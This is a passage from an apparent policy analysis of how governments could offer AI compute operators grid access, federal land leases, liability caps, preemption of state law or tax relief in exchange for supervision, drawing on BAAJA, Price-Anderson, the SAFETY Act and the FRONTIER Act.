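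Congress then passed a stronger measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which was the permitting bill that had advanced in the Senate six days after the midterm elections. It passed the Senate 62–33 on 19 November and the House 249–176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later. The act speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and power plants, and makes data centers pay more for electricity. In *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime*, Harder (2026) quotes a former Biden official who described protection for other electricity customers as "table stakes" for a deal.

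Suppose a data center's fair share of the existing transmission system is $15 million a year, and the new equipment built for it costs another $10 million a year. Federal policy has generally let a utility charge only the larger of the two amounts, $15 million. Under the new law the data center should pay $25 million. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reports an estimate that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old policy. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, provided the estimate, citing a consultancy's report.

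Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), an analysis of the bill as introduced in September, calculates that FERC could take about two and a half years to finish its rule on transmission prices. On that timetable, the rule might not be ready until spring 2029, after the next president takes office.

Texas passed a large-load law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It covers customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure is meant to expose developers who apply in several places for a single project. New customers must also be able to reduce their demand in a grid emergency. In return, serious projects should get a clearer route to connection, with fewer speculative projects ahead of them.

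| Arrangement | What operators receive | What operators give | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's order to PJM, 2025 | More ways to connect beside a power plant | Payment, limits on use or interruptions | PJM has filed rules and needs approval |
| Plans from six grid operators, 2026 | Quicker studies or earlier service in some regions | Deposits, upgrade costs or flexibility | FERC is considering them |
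| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, 2026 | Goodwill | Payment for new power and lines | Voluntary |
| Ratepayer Protection Act, 2026 | Nothing directly | Upgrade costs, if a state agrees | Blocked in the Senate |
| BAAJA, 2026 | Faster federal permits | Higher payments and financial guarantees | Law |
| Texas Senate Bill 6, 2025 | A clearer route to connection | Fees, disclosure and emergency cuts | Law |

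None of these arrangements covers who rents the chips or how well the operator protects a model's weights. The officials who wrote them wanted to keep the power supply reliable and household bills down, and an operator can help with both by paying more or using less power.

The new rules do give governments records that an AI supervisor could use to look for unregistered clusters. In October PJM began keeping a registry of large customers, and its November plan sets the threshold at 50 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 35,000 H100s. BAAJA also makes utilities separately report the electricity they sell to data centers. Operators received no particular benefit for being on PJM's registry, which supports the view that a government can impose registration without offering one.

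BAAJA also leaves Congress with less to offer in exchange for supervision, because operators get the faster permits whether or not they let anyone examine their customer records. If the next Congress wants to make that exchange, it will have to offer something more or take back some of what BAAJA gave.

### Federal land and the conditions that disappeared

The US government has tried once to exchange building sites for AI oversight. In January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each for frontier AI data centers. Developers would lease the land, pay for everything they built and bring enough new clean power to run it. Agencies would help them get permits and grid connections quickly.

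In return, the leases would require strong physical security, cybersecurity and checks on suppliers. Developers would also have to help the government assess the national security risks of the models they built there. These requirements are much closer to what AI supervisors want than anything in the power bills is. They also suit a benefit that consists of access to government land, because a government has an interest in what happens on its own land.

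Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before anyone had built a data center under it. His replacement order kept the offer of federal land and faster permits for large projects, but dropped the requirement to assess models. The Energy Department then chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Leases may still contain strict security terms, especially for sites beside a nuclear laboratory, but they no longer have to include any terms on AI safety.

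The next administration kept the benefit but dropped the conditions. Operators wanted the land and had no reason to defend the conditions. A president had also created the exchange by executive order, so the next president could cancel either half alone. A statute that let agencies lease land to AI data centers only on those conditions would have made it harder to drop the conditions and keep the leases.

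Federal land may now be worth more than it was in 2025. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, an analysis by an environmental group critical of much of the law, counts more than 35 data centers that the administration is considering on public lands. Local governments often can't stop them. Head Topics' *A significant energy bill on Capitol Hill advances* describes a proposal for up to 400 megawatts on Navy land in San Diego, where the city has no jurisdiction over what gets built. An operator that just lost a local vote might accept examiners in exchange for such a site. The neighbors would probably resent this, particularly if they had voted for the limit the operator was trying to avoid.

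A lease also gives the government continuing leverage over the operator. A 30-year lease can require regular inspections and set smaller penalties for smaller breaches. An operator that signs it agrees to the inspections in advance, which avoids most of the constitutional difficulty with permanent examiners.

A permit gives the government less leverage than a lease. NRDC warns that BAAJA makes it harder for a later administration to revoke or amend permits issued by the current one. Investors like this certainty because they don't want to lose a finished project after an election. But it would also make a supervisor's threat to revoke an operator's federal permit much weaker. The supervisor would do better to put inspection duties in the lease from the start.

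### The supervisor doesn't control the electricity

Outside federal land, an AI agency would have to persuade someone else to provide the benefit. Utilities connect most data centers, state regulators oversee the utilities, and regional grid operators plan the high-voltage system. FERC approves the grid operators' rules but leaves most decisions about retail customers to the states.

Even a grid operator has limited power to choose between customers. PJM expects to run short of power from 2027 and wanted emergency power cuts to fall first on new large loads that hadn't arranged matching supplies. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity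 customers* adds that FERC let state officials decide whom to cut off first.

If PJM couldn't treat data centers differently for reliability, doing so for AI safety would be even harder to justify. According to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8241*, the House bill of that name asserts that FERC already has authority to require special queues for data centers. Those queues would reward customers that pay for upgrades or agree to flexible use. Upgrades and flexible use affect the grid directly, while access to an operator's customer list doesn't.

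States have more freedom. BAAJA's September text let them hold an "open season", in which data centers compete for electrical service instead of joining a queue. The state would choose the projects that most benefit other electricity customers, so it would struggle to give credit for accepting an AI examiner, which doesn't lower those customers' bills. But the same text let states give data centers worse terms and lower priority than factories and other large customers. A state legislature could try to use that freedom to give data centers lower priority unless they accept inspections.

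Illinois would be an obvious place to try this, since it already requires audits of frontier developers and has authority over retail electric service. But an operator that disliked the terms could build in Indiana, much as a national bank could switch to a state charter.

Congress could link supervision to faster grid connection through a national certificate. The AI supervisor would decide which operators qualified, and utilities would have to study certified projects faster and meet a legal deadline. Without a deadline, an operator could seek supervision and still be refused the benefit, as Custodia was. Where a landlord holds the power contract, the certificate should depend on inspection terms in its tenants' leases.

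### What happens after the power comes on

Once a data center has full service, its operator no longer needs a better place in the queue. An operator could admit examiners for two years, get connected and then start refusing their requests. Cutting off the data center's electricity would be too drastic for most breaches, and a court might not allow it.

Connecting a site in stages gives the supervisor influence for longer. If a site gets 100 megawatts a year for five years, the supervisor could have the utility delay the next 100 when the operator breaks its promises. Machines already running would stay on, so a hospital that used them wouldn't lose service. The operator would lose growth, which may be what it wants most. The supervisor would lose this influence once the site reached its full size, unless the operator wanted another site.

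Interruptible service could also make the benefit ongoing. The Southwest Power Pool already offers a temporary version that can last up to seven years while the customer waits for a permanent connection. A supervisor could check each year whether the operator still qualified. Under PJM's proposed penalties, a customer would face a short suspension before losing service for good, which suggests a way to withdraw the benefit without closing a site at the first offense. But even a suspension could shut down a site with no other power, so an AI version would need to take away only the extra megawatts or raise the price.

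An operator that builds several sites would still care about its record, because a company that cheats in Ohio could lose its place in the grid connection queue in Virginia. Amazon, for example, will need many more connections. The threat wouldn't work on a specialist cloud company with one finished campus and no plans to expand.

### Who waits longer

If the grid has capacity for only one project, giving it to a supervised operator makes another applicant wait. Suppose a utility has 300 megawatts to spare, and a steel mill and two data centers each want all of it. One of the data centers applied last but has agreed to inspections. If the utility serves it first, the steel mill may have to wait four years for a new line, even though there is no reason to inspect the mill for AI risks.

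A government could limit the damage by reordering only the data centers in the queue. The steel mill would then keep its place, and an operator that refused inspections would bear the delay. That would also make inspections harder to refuse. The arrangement would be especially hard on small operators if the paperwork cost them as much as it cost Microsoft, so a threshold based on cluster size would be important.

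Faster studies needn't delay other projects if the developer pays for additional engineers, and interruptible service can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. These offers are easier to defend than a better place in the queue, but harder to reserve for supervised operators. If a data center can safely use spare power at night, other electricity customers benefit from its payments whether or not it is supervised. Refusing the service to an unsupervised operator would waste capacity that everyone helped to pay for.

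### Leaving the grid

Operators can also build their own power supply. xAI used gas turbines to run its first large data center in Memphis while it waited for more power from the grid. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarizes an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who expect developers to keep bypassing the usual connection process, including through fully off-grid power projects.

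Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, which he introduced in January 2026, would make this easier by exempting power systems from federal electricity regulation if they serve only new customers and have no physical connection to the grid. According to Mondaq, a system would lose its exemption as soon as it connected, even for backup. The bill has not become law, but New Hampshire, Ohio and Utah already allow some form of private electricity system.

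Some supporters of separate power systems value them partly for political independence. In *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics*, Fisher, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recommends them as insurance against a future president or state government that wants to cut off data centers. But a company that takes this advice to avoid a hostile electricity regulator would also escape an AI supervisor whose only leverage was grid access.

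Powering a site without the grid is expensive. When a power plant on the grid fails, hundreds of others can make up the difference. An isolated 300-megawatt site with six 50-megawatt turbines would need at least one spare, and probably two, in case a second turbine failed during repairs. It would also need fuel, and state and local permits for its emissions. Many operators will prefer to use turbines for a few years and connect to the grid later. A faster connection is still worth something to them, though less than if they had no power in the meantime.

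BAAJA could make both choices more attractive. Faster approval of transmission lines should eventually shorten the wait for grid power, and faster approval of gas pipelines should make private power plants easier to supply. An unnamed technology official told Harder that the heavier charges for grid customers could encourage more developers to leave the grid. If a government also required operators to accept examiners as a condition of connecting, it would add to that pressure. It could instead require supervision of every large cluster, on or off the grid, but that would be a duty rather than an exchange.

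### Bans make permission more valuable

Limits on new data centers would instead make it harder for operators to build. Fisher reported in early 2026 that New York was among the states considering a statewide ban, and more than 230 groups had called for a national moratorium. Texas has no such general ban, but by the end of 2025 large electricity users there had requested more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand the state's grid had ever served. Most of them therefore couldn't expect to connect soon, even with permission to build.

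A moratorium gives a state something to offer operators if the state can grant exceptions. Suppose a state pauses every new data center above 50 megawatts for three years, but lets an operator build if it pays for its own power and accepts AI inspections. The exception would cost the state no money and could be worth a lot to an operator that already has land and has ordered chips. Operators would call this coercion, and the state would need to explain how inspections addressed one of the reasons for the pause. That would be easier if lawmakers had listed the theft or misuse of AI models among those reasons, along with water and electricity bills.

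The exception would provide leverage only while the pause lasted. After that, competitors that had waited could build without inspections, so an operator that had accepted inspections early would want the duty to end or apply to everyone. Residents who had demanded a ban might also feel cheated if a company with good security were allowed to build.

Permission to build is harder to do without than a grid connection, though. A private power plant can replace the utility without exempting the building from zoning or environmental rules. Even the DATA Act would leave state and local decisions on sites in place. A state that made inspections a condition of building could therefore reach data centers that never connect to the grid, but operators could still move to another state.

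## Offering limits on liability and relief from state law

A company can avoid one state's inspectors by building in another, but moving won't protect it from lawsuits after a disaster. Congress can limit the cost of those lawsuits and can override state laws with federal law (preemption). Neither benefit requires public money at the start, or any land or electricity. Outside banking, nuclear power is the fullest American example of trading such benefits for supervision.

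### Nuclear power's liability cap

In the 1950s Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, but insurers wouldn't sell enough coverage for a serious accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each power company bought as much private insurance as it could get, about $60 million at the time. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the companies owed nothing beyond that total.

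Congress later phased out the government's share and made the industry cover itself. Under figures from 2023 and 2024, a large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every company with a large reactor pays into a second layer, up to about $158 million per reactor. Regulators can add 5 percent if claims and legal costs exceed both layers. The US has about 95 such reactors, so the two layers, with the extra 5 percent, come to about $16.3 billion, and the industry's liability stops there. The cap also covers the plant's builders and suppliers.

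Suppose an accident causes $4 billion of damage. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the other $3.5 billion at about $37 million per reactor, so a company with 20 reactors owes about $740 million, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. No company has to pay more than about $25 million a year per reactor, so full payment would take two years.

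If the damage is $30 billion, the industry pays $16.3 billion and the victims are left $13.7 billion short. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but doesn't promise an amount. Damage on that scale is possible, since the owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen (over $65 billion) in compensation. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million.

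The cap comes with some of the most intrusive inspections in American industry. A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the NRC has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The plant must give them office space and the same access as its own employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

But Congress had required licenses in 1954, three years before it passed Price-Anderson, so the industry didn't accept inspectors in return for the liability cap. Congress added the cap because companies were reluctant to enter the business without one. AI companies are already building rapidly without a cap, so Congress has less reason to offer them one and they have less reason to make concessions for it.

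Nobody knows exactly what the nuclear cap is worth, because its value depends on very rare accidents. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it saved about $22 million per reactor per year. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at about $600,000. An AI cap would be even harder to value, since nobody has decades of data on AI accidents.

### What the victims received

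In the 1970s, two organizations and 40 people who lived near planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, which was then $560 million. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional, partly because he found that accident victims would lose their right to full damages and receive nothing in return.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the district judge in *Duke Power* (1978). The Court doubted that the Constitution requires Congress to provide a substitute when it takes away a right to sue, but held that Price-Anderson provided a fair one in any case. Without the act, a victim might have spent years proving that the power company was at fault and then found that it had no money left. Under the act, a fund would be available, and after a serious enough accident the companies had to give up the defense that they weren't at fault. The Court also gave weight to Congress's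 commitment to act if the fund ran out.

The Court thought it rational for Congress to cap liability because private companies might not have built the nuclear plants otherwise. Congress would need a different reason for an AI cap, since the data centers already exist. It could argue that the cap brings operators under supervision and guarantees victims some money. Courts usually defer to Congress on economic laws, so that argument would probably be enough, especially if the law also made claims easier to win.

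### Certifying security products

Congress offered more limited protection from liability after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Companies that made security products feared that one failure could ruin them. Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, a company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review an anti-terrorism product or service. If the department approves it, the company must carry a set amount of insurance and owes no more than that amount if the product fails in a terrorist attack.

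Suppose the department tells the maker of a stadium screening system to carry $50 million of insurance, and terrorists then get past the system and cause $400 million of harm. The maker's liability stops at $50 million, and victims can't sue the stadium for using the system. A higher level of approval, called certification, gives that company a defense that can defeat the claims entirely, unless the maker lied to the department when it applied.

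This is a good model for an AI supervisor in some ways. Companies apply voluntarily, and each gets the liability shield only after officials have reviewed its product. Approval typically lasts five to eight years, and the company has to report significant changes. A supervisor could certify a compute operator's customer checks and building security on similar terms.

The act also shows how angry people can get about limits on liability. After a gunman killed dozens of concertgoers in Las Vegas in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than a thousand victims, arguing that the act barred their claims because its security contractor was certified. MGM and its insurers eventually agreed to pay up to $800 million, and no court ruled on the argument.

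### California drops the shield

California considered a similar exchange for AI. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, an early draft of Senate Bill 813 would have let private organizations certify AI developers. A certified developer would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage, unless its intentional misconduct caused the harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a heavily amended version of the bill on 9 September 2026, which no longer appears to include the legal defense. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the law as a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations that will assess AI models and systems. CIO Dive reports that they will check whether AI systems comply with state law. The law takes effect on 1 January. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their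 independence.

A developer that volunteers for an assessment may gain a selling point, but it will still face the same lawsuits as one that doesn't. Perhaps few developers will volunteer unless customers or insurers start asking for the results.

### A safe harbor for professional tools

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would create a safe harbor for developers of AI products that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients, protecting those developers from liability if they meet stated conditions.

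The developer would have to publish a description of its model's training, testing and limits, along with the main instructions that shape the model's behavior. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a new failure. If a radiologist relied on the model and it missed a tumor, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. A developer that acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose this protection.

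The RISE Act has not passed, and it will expire with the current Congress in January. It would require publication, but no official would examine the company. It would also do little about the dangers that most concern AI supervisors. If thieves stole a model and used it to attack a power grid, the safe harbor wouldn't apply because no professional would be serving a client.

### What the FRONTIER Act asks and offers

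The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), offers relief from state law instead of protection from lawsuits. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with 50,000 chips, each achieving 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would exceed that threshold in about 58 days.

All such developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that have over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to register every year, publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit of whether they followed it.

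The heaviest duties would fall on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years. They would have to hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their safety practices are good enough. The organization would have access to their records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

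King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out two gaps. A company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the heaviest duties because it had little revenue. And officials could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

In exchange, the version introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill with Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen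 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard".

Developers could still face ordinary lawsuits under the bill, because it keeps general state laws, which would normally include negligence law. The bill does protect licensed verifiers. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This might persuade cautious auditors to take the work. It would also weaken their financial reason to be thorough, though they could still lose their licenses.

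Preemption would also be a poor tool for a supervisor, because a developer would get it without doing anything. If OpenAI refused to give a verifier its records, the government could seek a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but OpenAI would still be exempt from state audit rules. Congress would be making the exchange with the industry as a whole. A bank, by contrast, can lose its own deposit insurance while its competitors keep theirs.

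### How the offer shrank

The bill began as part of a much larger draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Each version since then has offered industry less.

| Version | State laws that would give way | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws on how developers build AI models | Three years, unless Congress renewed it |
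| July bill | Developer duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | No end date |
| November revision | Only those duties that protect the public less than the federal ones | Not yet clear, because Trahan has released only a summary |

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's 19 November summary calls the new approach "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, and states could require more.

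California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents. Both the July bill and the revision would replace that deadline with a federal one of 72 hours. If another state then set a deadline of 48 hours, a developer could ignore it under the July bill but would have to meet it under the revision. If a third state required assessments every three months, the developer would have to do those too under the revision, so it would end up following the strictest state on each point.

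The revision would therefore remove mainly the duties that a developer could easily meet once it followed the federal rules. That would spare companies some paperwork and the risk of separate state penalties, but it wouldn't give them the single national standard they wanted.

There might also be disputes about which law is stricter. A state might set a shorter reporting deadline, such as 48 hours, but cover fewer kinds of incident than federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether such a law is more protective. Until courts settled that question, a developer would probably obey both laws to be safe.

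### Who objected

Many state lawmakers opposed the June draft. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent who signed a letter against preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), they came from 42 states and warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the provision in court. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI safety bill had failed after the White House opposed it.

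Safety and consumer groups were divided. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the head of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, as saying the June draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, won over some critics. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the June draft "net-negative as written" but considered the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

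In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, still raised a serious objection to the July bill: preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write licensing rules. The biggest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. If the department and the developers used all the time allowed, companies could be exempt from state audits for 18 months or more before anyone assessed them under federal law. A better bill would suspend a state duty only once the federal duty replacing it was working.

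The industry would have preferred a uniform standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned about states defining AI products differently and said smaller companies would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions.

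The White House has tried to give companies relief from state law without asking for much in return. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, but if the task force wins enough cases, companies will have less reason to accept federal supervision in exchange for the same relief.

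For now, Congress is moving away from offering relief from state law. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal rules that prevent states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. None of the three panelists Keith covered was confident that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

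### What a compute operator could owe today

All these AI proposals focus on developers. The FRONTIER Act defines a developer as a company that builds, trains or owns a model, so a company that only rents out chips would have none of the main duties and gain nothing from preemption. A state could still order it to check its customers. But the bill could affect the company in an emergency, because a suspension order also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer break it. An operator that kept running a suspended model could therefore face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

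An operator needs little protection from lawsuits over a customer's model. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips to train a model, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital could sue the operator for negligence, but it would need to show that the operator had a duty to prevent the harm. American courts don't usually require a company to control its customers, and they often treat a crime by someone else as breaking the link between the company's conduct and the harm.

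The hospital could also argue that the operator had knowingly helped. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued social media companies because the Islamic State group had used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that providing the same service to everyone wasn't enough without some deliberate participation in the attack. Many operators would also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from most claims over information that other people provide, although courts haven't settled how it applies to AI.

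State law on AI has so far focused on companies other than compute operators. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes a law that stops businesses that developed, modified or used an AI from avoiding blame by claiming that it acted autonomously. The law probably doesn't cover a company that only supplied the chips.

An operator that gets closer to its customer takes on more legal risk. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit to continue against Google over a chatbot made by another company, Character.AI. A mother blamed the chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She argued that Google knew about the dangers and had helped Character.AI, partly by supplying computing infrastructure. The two companies had unusually close links, as Character.AI's founders had worked at Google and later returned. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court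 decided whether Google was liable.

Operators face more liability for their own mistakes. If thieves copy a model's weights because an operator left a server unprotected, the developer can sue for breach of contract, though cloud contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees. Companies such as Google and Meta that develop their own models also face a developer's liability, so they would value a limit on liability much more than an operator that only rents out computing power would.

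Supervision could increase an operator's liability. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible if it takes on a safety task and does it carelessly. An operator that checks a customer and misses a warning sign leaves a written record of the failure, whereas one that never asks what its customers are doing can plead ignorance.

Banks have a narrow legal protection against a similar problem. Since 1992, federal law has protected them from lawsuits by customers they report for suspicious transactions. Compute operators would want the same protection for reporting customers, and for stopping a workload when the government orders it. Congress should probably give it to them, but it would only offset a burden that supervision creates, so it would give operators no reason to seek supervision.

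### Creating a liability in order to limit it

Stronger protection from liability would become valuable to operators if Congress first made them liable. Suppose an operator faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a customer's model will cause $10 billion of damage, and a 2 percent chance that a court would then make the operator pay all of it. Its expected cost is $200,000 a year, far less than the $6 million that a permanent team of 20 examiners might cost. If a new law made the operator responsible for the whole loss, its expected cost would rise to $10 million a year. A $500 million cap would reduce that to $500,000, saving the operator $9.5 million a year, more than the examiners cost.

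These odds are illustrative, and the size of the change matters more than the exact numbers. Congress would be creating a danger for operators and then offering to reduce it. Operators would fight the first step, and a Congress strong enough to win that fight might be able to order most of the supervision directly. The cap could still help get operators' consent to unannounced visits or permanent examiners, which raise more constitutional problems.

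States could also create the liability themselves. If several of them made operators pay for harm caused by customers they hadn't checked, the operators might ask Congress for a national cap. Congress could then make supervision a condition of the cap. This would work only if the federal cap displaced the state laws, and the new Democratic majority is already uncomfortable with displacing state AI laws.

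Of all state and local rules, operators most want to escape those on building. Congress could give a supervised operator a federal certificate that overrides local limits on data centers, as it has done for interstate gas pipelines. This would be worth far more to a data center landlord than relief from audits of AI developers. But few members of Congress would want to support it after November's local votes on data centers.

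### Care and compensation

Any cap on liability can make companies less careful. Suppose an operator could spend $12 million a year on security that would reduce expected harm to outsiders by $20 million. If it were liable for all the harm, it would spend the money. But if the cap left it responsible for only a quarter of the harm, the security would save it $5 million, so it would have a financial reason not to buy it.

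The comparison with full liability is a little unfair, because bankruptcy also limits what a company pays. A specialist cloud company with $2 billion in assets can't pay victims $10 billion, even if a court orders it to. Required insurance could leave those victims better off. If ten operators each promised to pay $1 billion after a disaster, on top of $500 million of insurance at the site responsible, victims could collect $10.5 billion.

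A shared pool also gives companies a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because an accident at one plant could hurt every operator. Private insurers might also discourage carelessness by charging careless operators more. But AI insurance may be hard to buy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

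Congress could also deny the cap to an operator that behaved recklessly. Victims would then have to prove recklessness, which could take years, but a supervisor's records would help. If examiners had told an operator three times to repair a broken access system, a court would have good evidence that the operator had ignored a known danger. Bank examination reports are confidential, so Congress would have to let victims use such findings in court.

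An operator that hid something from its examiners should lose the cap too, just as a company that lies in its SAFETY Act application can lose that law's strongest protection. But many insurers can refuse to pay if a customer conceals an important fact, and victims shouldn't lose their compensation because the operator lied. The law would need to make the insurer pay victims first and then let it recover the money from the operator.

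## Offering tax relief, public contracts and emergency credit

A tax break costs the public money as soon as a company uses it, while a liability cap may never cost anything. Most states already give data centers large tax breaks, usually in return for investment and jobs. Governments also buy computing from the same companies, and the federal government has begun lending to the industry's suppliers.

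### What states give up

Texas has one of the largest exemptions, and The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption* sets out its terms. A data center qualifies if it has at least 100,000 square feet, invests $200 million over five years and creates 20 jobs that pay above the local average. Its operator then pays none of the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling, generators, software or electricity for up to 15 years. A site with $500 million of investment and 40 jobs gets 20 years.

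An operator that buys $1 billion of equipment therefore saves $62.5 million, enough to fund 20 examiners for about ten years.

Legislators didn't expect the exemptions to cost so much. The first Texas estimate was $14.6 million for 2014 and 2015, and the estimate for 2028 and 2029 is $3.3 billion. Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it* quotes a Virginia senator who said his state had expected to lose at most $1.54 million a year. The costs in the table come from Good Jobs First, a group that opposes these subsidies, as reported by AutoInformed. The table's Virginia figure includes local taxes, so the states aren't strictly comparable.

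| State | Recent yearly cost | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (2026 projection) | Efforts to limit the exemption struggled |
| Virginia | Nearly $2 billion (2025) | Legislators kept the exemption but taxed data centers' electricity |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion (2025) | The governor paused it for new applicants |
| Texas | $1.3 billion (2026) | Legislators filed bills to repeal it |

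The job conditions are easy to meet. The Bond Buyer notes that Illinois also requires 20 jobs, and that 22 of its 27 subsidized data centers created exactly 20. Virginia's operators reported 1,610 new jobs in fiscal 2025 and $33.2 billion of exempt purchases. At the state's 5.3 percent rate, that is about $1.1 million of tax relief per job. This estimate is rough because a job can last for years and most of the industry's work comes during construction.

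Even these conditions need checking. Texas has certified 138 data centers and audited 20, six of which had failed to meet the requirements. A state that wanted to see customer records in return for the exemption would need auditors with much more technical skill.

National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) disputes that the exemption is a privilege. It argues that a sales tax should fall on final consumers, and that states nearly always exempt the equipment businesses use to make their products. If so, a state that taxed only operators that refused examiners would be penalizing them, much as Congress penalized state banks with its tax on banknotes. This is a reasonable point about tax policy, but an operator would still want to avoid a $62.5 million bill, whether it was a penalty or the loss of a privilege.

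### Changing the terms later

States can close these programs to newcomers. *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in June. Arizona froze its exemption through 2029, according to *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026). The governor of Illinois announced a two-year suspension in February.

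Terms are harder to change for companies that have already built. One Texas bill would let the 138 certified sites keep their exemption until it expires. Another would reportedly end the exemption for everyone, and 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed it by the evening it was filed. When Virginia's Senate voted to end its exemption early, the governor's office was wary of "going back on" the state's commitments to businesses that had invested there, AP (2026) reported.

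The Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and in *Piqua Branch v. Knoop* (1853) the Supreme Court used this rule to stop Ohio from raising a bank's taxes above the level set in its charter. Modern courts look for a much clearer promise, so a legislature can usually end an exemption that appears only in the tax code. An operator that signed an agreement with the state has a better claim to keep its tax relief until the agreement expires.

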